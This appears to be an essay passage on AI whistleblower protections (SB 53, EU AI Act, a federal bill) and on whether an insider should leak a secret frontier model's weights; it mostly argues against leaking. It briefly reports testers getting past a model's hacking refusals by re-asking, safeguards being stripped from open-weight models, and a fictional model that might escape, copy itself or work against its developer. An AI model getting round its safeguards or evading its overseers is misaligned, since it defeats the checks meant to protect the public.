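According to the text published by FindLaw, covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

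An older California law lets any employee, covered or not, report a violation of law to the government or within the company. SB 53 adds new violations that employees can report. For example, large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. An employee who knows that a company has lied about such a risk can now tell the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate.

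Large developers must also offer covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them monthly on any investigation, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

Employers can usually give another reason for dismissing an employee who raises concerns. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination, which she denies. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue,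 though the employee can also win damages.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive is broader. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the Directive to breaches of the Act. People who report these breaches have been protected against retaliation since 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The EU's AI Office started enforcing the Act the same day, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced.

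The Directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, although artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may be slow to implement the change. People can report within the company or to the authorities. The AI Office has its own online reporting tool. According to eucrim, the Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and, within three months (six in exceptional cases), to give feedback on what it has done.

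AIWI says the Directive's protection against retaliation covers people whose contracts are governed by EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a tip, but probably cannot rely on the Directive if the company finds out and fires them.

Unlike SB 53, the Directive also protects some people who go to the press. They qualify if they have reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that the authorities would not deal with the problem or could not protect them from retaliation. They also need reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. A leaked test report might satisfy that condition, but publishing weights probably would not, since an employee could nearly always show the breach by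 disclosing less.

### The federal bill

By the autumn of 2026, Congress had considered but not passed a national law to protect AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to a committee. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote. In mid-September, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that Congress was not expected to vote on AI regulation soon.

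The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. The protection would cover reports to a regulator, law enforcement, any member of Congress or a manager, but not to the press. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and twice their lost pay, and companies could not make staff sign these rights away.

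The U.S. Senate bill would protect only "lawful" acts, so it would not protect someone who stole weights. It encourages staff to report any security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI. SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident if it leads to death, injury or loss of property. Under both, an employee who warned that a colleague could leak a model would have a much better claim to protection than the colleague who leaked it.

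### Who can safely receive the information

An American AI employee with evidence of danger is therefore safest going to a government official, ideally with a lawyer's help. But the official may not be able to do much. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law, and that the state agency that receives incident reports from companies has no clear power to make those companies change.

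An employee who has tried this route without success could meet Delmas's condition for going public, but American law would still offer little protection, even if the employee gave a reporter a single page with no usable technical detail. The law is much stricter than the ethical tests for this kind of disclosure about conduct.

None of these laws names private evaluators as protected recipients. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 could not rely on a rule that made it safe to talk to outside safety groups. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), by Koch and two other advocates, argues that when oversight is voluntary, a company shares what it wants and hides the rest. Staff who disclose what the company hides risk their jobs.

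Legislators could reduce that risk by approving evaluators and protecting employees who confidentially report serious dangers to them. They could require the evaluators to keep the material secure, and protect employees only for disclosing the information needed to show the danger. This would address much of the concern about letting employees give company secrets to any private group they trust.

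None of these laws protects publishing model weights, nor would the proposed reform. The ethical tests do not justify it either, at least where the weights are dangerous and a document could have proved the same wrongdoing.

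## A lab withholds a model: telling the public or leaking the weights

Suppose an AI company has trained a model much stronger than anything on sale. Its staff use the model every day, but the company has told nobody outside about it. The company is more secretive than Anthropic and OpenAI were in 2026, when the public knew that they had stronger unreleased models. An engineer at the company can read its internal announcements and copy the weights. She thinks the secrecy is wrong and wants to end it.

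### What the insider can do

| Option | What the public gets | Who can run the model afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a regulator | Nothing directly, though the regulator may act | The company |
| Tell a legislator | Possibly hearings at which executives have to answer questions | The company |
| Tell an outside evaluator | Possibly a report, if the company lets the evaluator in | The company |
| Tell a reporter, without documents | An allegation that the company can deny | The company |
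| Give a reporter a dated internal announcement | Good evidence that the model exists and that the company hid it | The company |
| Let outsiders use the model through her account | A brief look at what it can do | Outsiders too, until the company cuts them off |
| Give the weights to one government or company | Nothing, unless the recipient talks | The company and the recipient |
| Post the weights online | The model itself | Anyone with suitable computers |

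A regulator may already know something about the model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. A developer has to publish a report about a model only when it makes the model available to outsiders, so the lab could obey the law without telling the public that this model exists.

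An employee's report to the attorney general is also exempt from the public records law. The attorney general may pass it to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first consider trade secrets and security. Going to a regulator can therefore lead to action, but the public may learn nothing new.

A dated announcement would tell the public much more, even if it were a single page with the technical details blacked out.

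Posting the weights would give people the model but little information about the company. The files would not show when executives learned of a danger, what the company was using the model for, or why it kept the model secret. Outsiders might not even be sure who made it.

### How the grievance affects the choice

The engineer might think that the company is hiding a danger. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what outsiders need to know to judge the risk from a model that a company uses internally, including how long the model works without human direction, how many of the changes to the company's training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested the systems that monitor the model. The weights contain none of this, so company documents would be better evidence. Leaking the weights would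 also spread the danger the engineer was warning about, which is one reason a leak would not have served the sources who told Axios about dangerous unreleased models.

Alternatively, she might think the company has misled people. If its chief executive had told a Senate committee that the company had nothing stronger than its public models, a dated announcement could prove him wrong. Posting the weights would show that a stronger model exists now, but not that he knew about it when he testified.

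Her complaint could instead be that the company has too much power. Charnock and colleagues note that secret internal use can concentrate power within a company, or let a few insiders misuse a very capable system with no outside check. A conduct disclosure could reveal who has access to the model and what they do with it, but the company would still be the only one that had it. Theodore Hall faced the same problem with the American bomb, and it can make leaking the weights look necessary.

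She is in a better position than Hall was, because the monopolist she faces is a company rather than a government. A government could limit what the company does with the model or require it to give others access, but only if it knows the model exists. Even someone who cares only about power therefore has good reason to start by revealing that it exists. This is less promising if officials already know about the model and want it for themselves. She would then have to rely on legislators, courts and voters, who would need evidence of what both the company and the officials were doing.

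### The case for leaking the weights

The best argument for a leak is that politics may be too slow. A company can use a strong model to build a stronger one. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed that staff using its Mythos Preview model had become four times as productive on average. If each model speeds up work on the next, competitors may never catch up, and a law that takes two years to pass may come too late. A leak would take effect immediately, and the company could not undo it.

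A leak would also let outsiders study the model without the company's permission. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that some safety research, including some of the institute's own, is impossible without the weights. Casper and colleagues point out that when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, independent researchers could study the safety of a system close to the frontier.

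Finally, more people could benefit, because anyone with the weights can adapt a model to their own work, keep their data private and pay only for computing power. More than 200 companies and other organisations made this case for open-weight models in Microsoft's letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They added that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'. The engineer could use most of these arguments to defend a leak.

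### What a leak would do in practice

A leak would end the company's exclusive possession of the model but would not affect its data centres. A university could probably rent enough chips to run one copy, but only the largest companies and a few governments have enough to run the number of copies needed to transform AI research. The leak might therefore replace a monopoly with a small group of powerful owners, which is an improvement only if the new owners are reasonably trustworthy.

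A leak would also put lawful users at a disadvantage. A hospital or an established business would hesitate to build on stolen weights because the lab could sue. Criminals and hostile governments would not worry about a lawsuit, so a leak would probably produce less of the benefit of an open release and just as much of the harm.

A rival government might gain a great deal from leaked weights. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that China could use stolen internal models for military purposes, hacking and faster AI research. Chinese developers could also train smaller, cheaper models on the stolen model's outputs, a technique called distillation. That would partly make up for a shortage of chips, though a smaller model may lose some of the original's abilities.

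Criminals need much less computing power than researchers do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 study of Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each.

AISI tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, in a simulated attack on a company's network. Each attempt cost an estimated $46, but on average the model stalled at about the eleventh of 32 steps. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. A much stronger leaked model might get further at a price many criminals could afford.

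The letter's signatories are right that defenders need good models too, but a leak would give attackers the model on the same day. AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. Anthropic used this approach with Mythos. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, so an early leak could have left defenders with much less time to prepare.

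The leaked model could also lose its safeguards, like any model whose weights are public. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Casper and colleagues report that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

If an engineer leaked the weights, other companies would probably become more secretive. They could let fewer employees access their weights, watch staff more closely and give outside evaluators less access, which would make the next case of wrongdoing harder to expose. A leak could also distract from the original complaint. After LLaMA leaked, two senators asked Meta what it had done to prevent the leak, and politicians might likewise focus more on how the engineer took the weights than on why the company had hidden its model.

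### Publishing weights with permission

The signatories of the July letter want developers to be free to publish their own models, but they do not defend leaks. They admit that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They also distinguish between lawful ways of learning from other companies' models and "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", which they say "raise legitimate concerns". OpenAI signed the letter, but that did not commit it to publishing every model it trains.

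A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can prepare by removing dangerous material from the training data and testing how easily users can undo the safeguards. Casper and colleagues also recommend releasing a model in stages, so that the developer can watch how people use it through limited access and change its plans before publishing the weights. The developer can also warn software makers about flaws the model has found and give lawful users a licence. A leaker can do little of this, and a leak prevents anyone else from deciding that the model is too dangerous to publish.

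Supporters of open models can also argue for them publicly. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that policymakers in Washington debated a ban on open weights that summer and decided against it. This may not satisfy an engineer whose company will never publish its model, but she can ask legislators to require public access, and they could give the developer time to make the release safer.

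### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows what the decision depends on:

**value of leak = L × (b − h) − S**

L is the number of months until someone publishes a comparable open-weight model. The leak's monthly benefit is b and its monthly harm is h. Both stop counting after L months, because people would then have had a similar model anyway. S is the lasting harm, such as greater secrecy or irreparable damage.

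*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides a recent estimate of L. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, so L is about three months. Suppose that b is 10, h is 6 and S is 20, which are invented values in arbitrary units. The leak is then worth 3 × (10 − 6) − 20 = −8, so it does more harm than good.

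| Case | L | b | h | S | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 10 | 6 | 20 | −8 |
| Smaller lasting cost | 3 | 10 | 6 | 10 | +2 |
| Model seven months ahead of public ones | 10 | 10 | 6 | 20 | +20 |
| Seven months ahead and more harmful | 10 | 10 | 12 | 20 | −40 |

With the starting values for b, h and S, the leak becomes worthwhile if L is more than five months, which is within the range of published estimates. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in May, while *How far behind are open models?* found four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests with private questions. These estimates measure how far open models trail closed models that are already available. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For a withheld model, L should therefore include its lead over the available closed models, and the last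 two cases add seven months for this.

A longer lead strengthens the case for leaking if the monthly benefit is greater than the monthly harm, and weakens it if the harm is greater. Benefit and harm are probably connected, because a model far ahead of the rest is likely to be both more useful and more dangerous. Even a 1 percent chance each month of a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm would add 10 to h and lower the starting case from −8 to −38.

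The harm may also last longer than the benefit. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag for hacking than Epoch AI had found for general ability. If all the harm came from hacking, there could be four months of benefit and six and a half months of harm. With the other starting values unchanged, the result would be 4 × 10 − 6.5 × 6 − 20 = −19, compared with −4 if both lasted four months.

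A leak might also prevent one company from dominating everyone else for decades. The formula can include this benefit as a reduction in S, and a large enough reduction would justify almost any leak. But if an open-weight model will catch up in three months, lasting domination is unlikely unless the company can use those months to pull much further ahead. This argument for leaking is therefore most plausible when L is long, which is also when a dangerous leak would do the most damage.

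The formula compares leaking the weights with doing nothing, but the engineer should compare leaking with giving a reporter the announcement, which might achieve much of what she wants at far less risk. The announcement could be the better choice even if the formula gives leaking a slightly positive value.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast from April 2025, includes both a leaked memo and a theft of weights. In January 2027, an invented American company, OpenBrain, decides not to release its model Agent-2, partly because its safety team thinks the model might be able to escape and copy itself. Only a small group of staff, a few dozen American officials and some Chinese spies know what it can do.

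China steals Agent-2's weights in February, and the public gains nothing from the theft. The White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, the Chinese company that receives the model. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. Using the stolen model narrows DeepCent's gap with OpenBrain, but by August it is still progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has less computing power.

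In May the government also requires security clearances for staff, and OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they might become whistleblowers.

In October a whistleblower gives the New York Times an internal memo arguing that a newer model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. The public hears of Agent-4 for the first time, Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign leaders call for a pause. The government sets up a committee with the company to oversee the project, and worried researchers present their case to it. The scenario has one ending in which the company slows down and another in which it keeps racing, so the leak does not determine the outcome. But it gives people who had known nothing about the model a chance to influence the decision without needing a copy of Agent-4.

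The scenario's authors chose how Congress and China would react, so it is not evidence of what would happen. They also say that their forecast becomes much less certain after 2026. The thief is a foreign state rather than a principled insider, so the scenario is little help in predicting who would leak. It is still useful for illustrating how differently the two disclosures could work. The memo also causes harm in the scenario, as Russian and Chinese propaganda amplifies the public anger and allies are furious that the United States misled them about its models.

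### How reporting could remove the reason to leak

If companies had to tell the public about powerful models they were using internally, an insider would not need to reveal that such models existed. Current law requires less. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that under SB 53, companies must publish their approach to assessing a model's risks before using it extensively inside the company. Those risks include the model evading oversight. But the published approach can be general and does not have to identify any particular model.

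The law also applies only above its threshold for training computation, so a company could keep a very capable model outside the rules by training it more efficiently. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it gets around the promise by defining deployment as release to outsiders. SB 53's requirement for public reports has a similar gap.

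Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report on internal models every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details. They give priority to four subjects:

- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
- what safeguards the company uses
- which worrying behaviours it looks for and how it would respond
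- how many changes to its training process a human expert reviews

Reporting how internal models differ from public ones would be enough to end the secrecy in the engineer's case. It would reveal roughly how strong the hidden model was without helping anyone run it. One risk is that competitors might respond by speeding up their own work. Charnock and colleagues would limit this risk by delaying some details and giving others only to regulators.

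Some companies have begun to publish similar information voluntarily. Anthropic reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published how their models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, has changed over time. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that companies rarely share such data and that pretraining loss does not depend on later training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without changing its published loss.

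Reports are useful only if someone can check them. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a false report leaves a written record. This is too optimistic if nobody outside the company can see the model. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for a leading AI company.

Outside evaluators can help. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of the risks. But the companies still control much of what evaluators can publish. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say what important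 evidence was missing. This is much better than publishing nothing, though readers have to trust METR's judgment about the evidence they cannot see.

Mandatory reports would also make it easier to expose a company that lied. If the company had to report every three months whether it was using a model much stronger than its public ones, an insider could disprove a false report with one dated page. She would not have to persuade anyone that the subject mattered or release technical material to show what the model could do.

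Reporting would do less for someone who objects to the company's power, since the company would keep the model. But legislators would know about the model early enough to act, and could require the company to give outside researchers access or to sell its services to competitors on fair terms. An insider who wanted legislators to make the company publish the weights could campaign for that openly, without having to reveal a secret.
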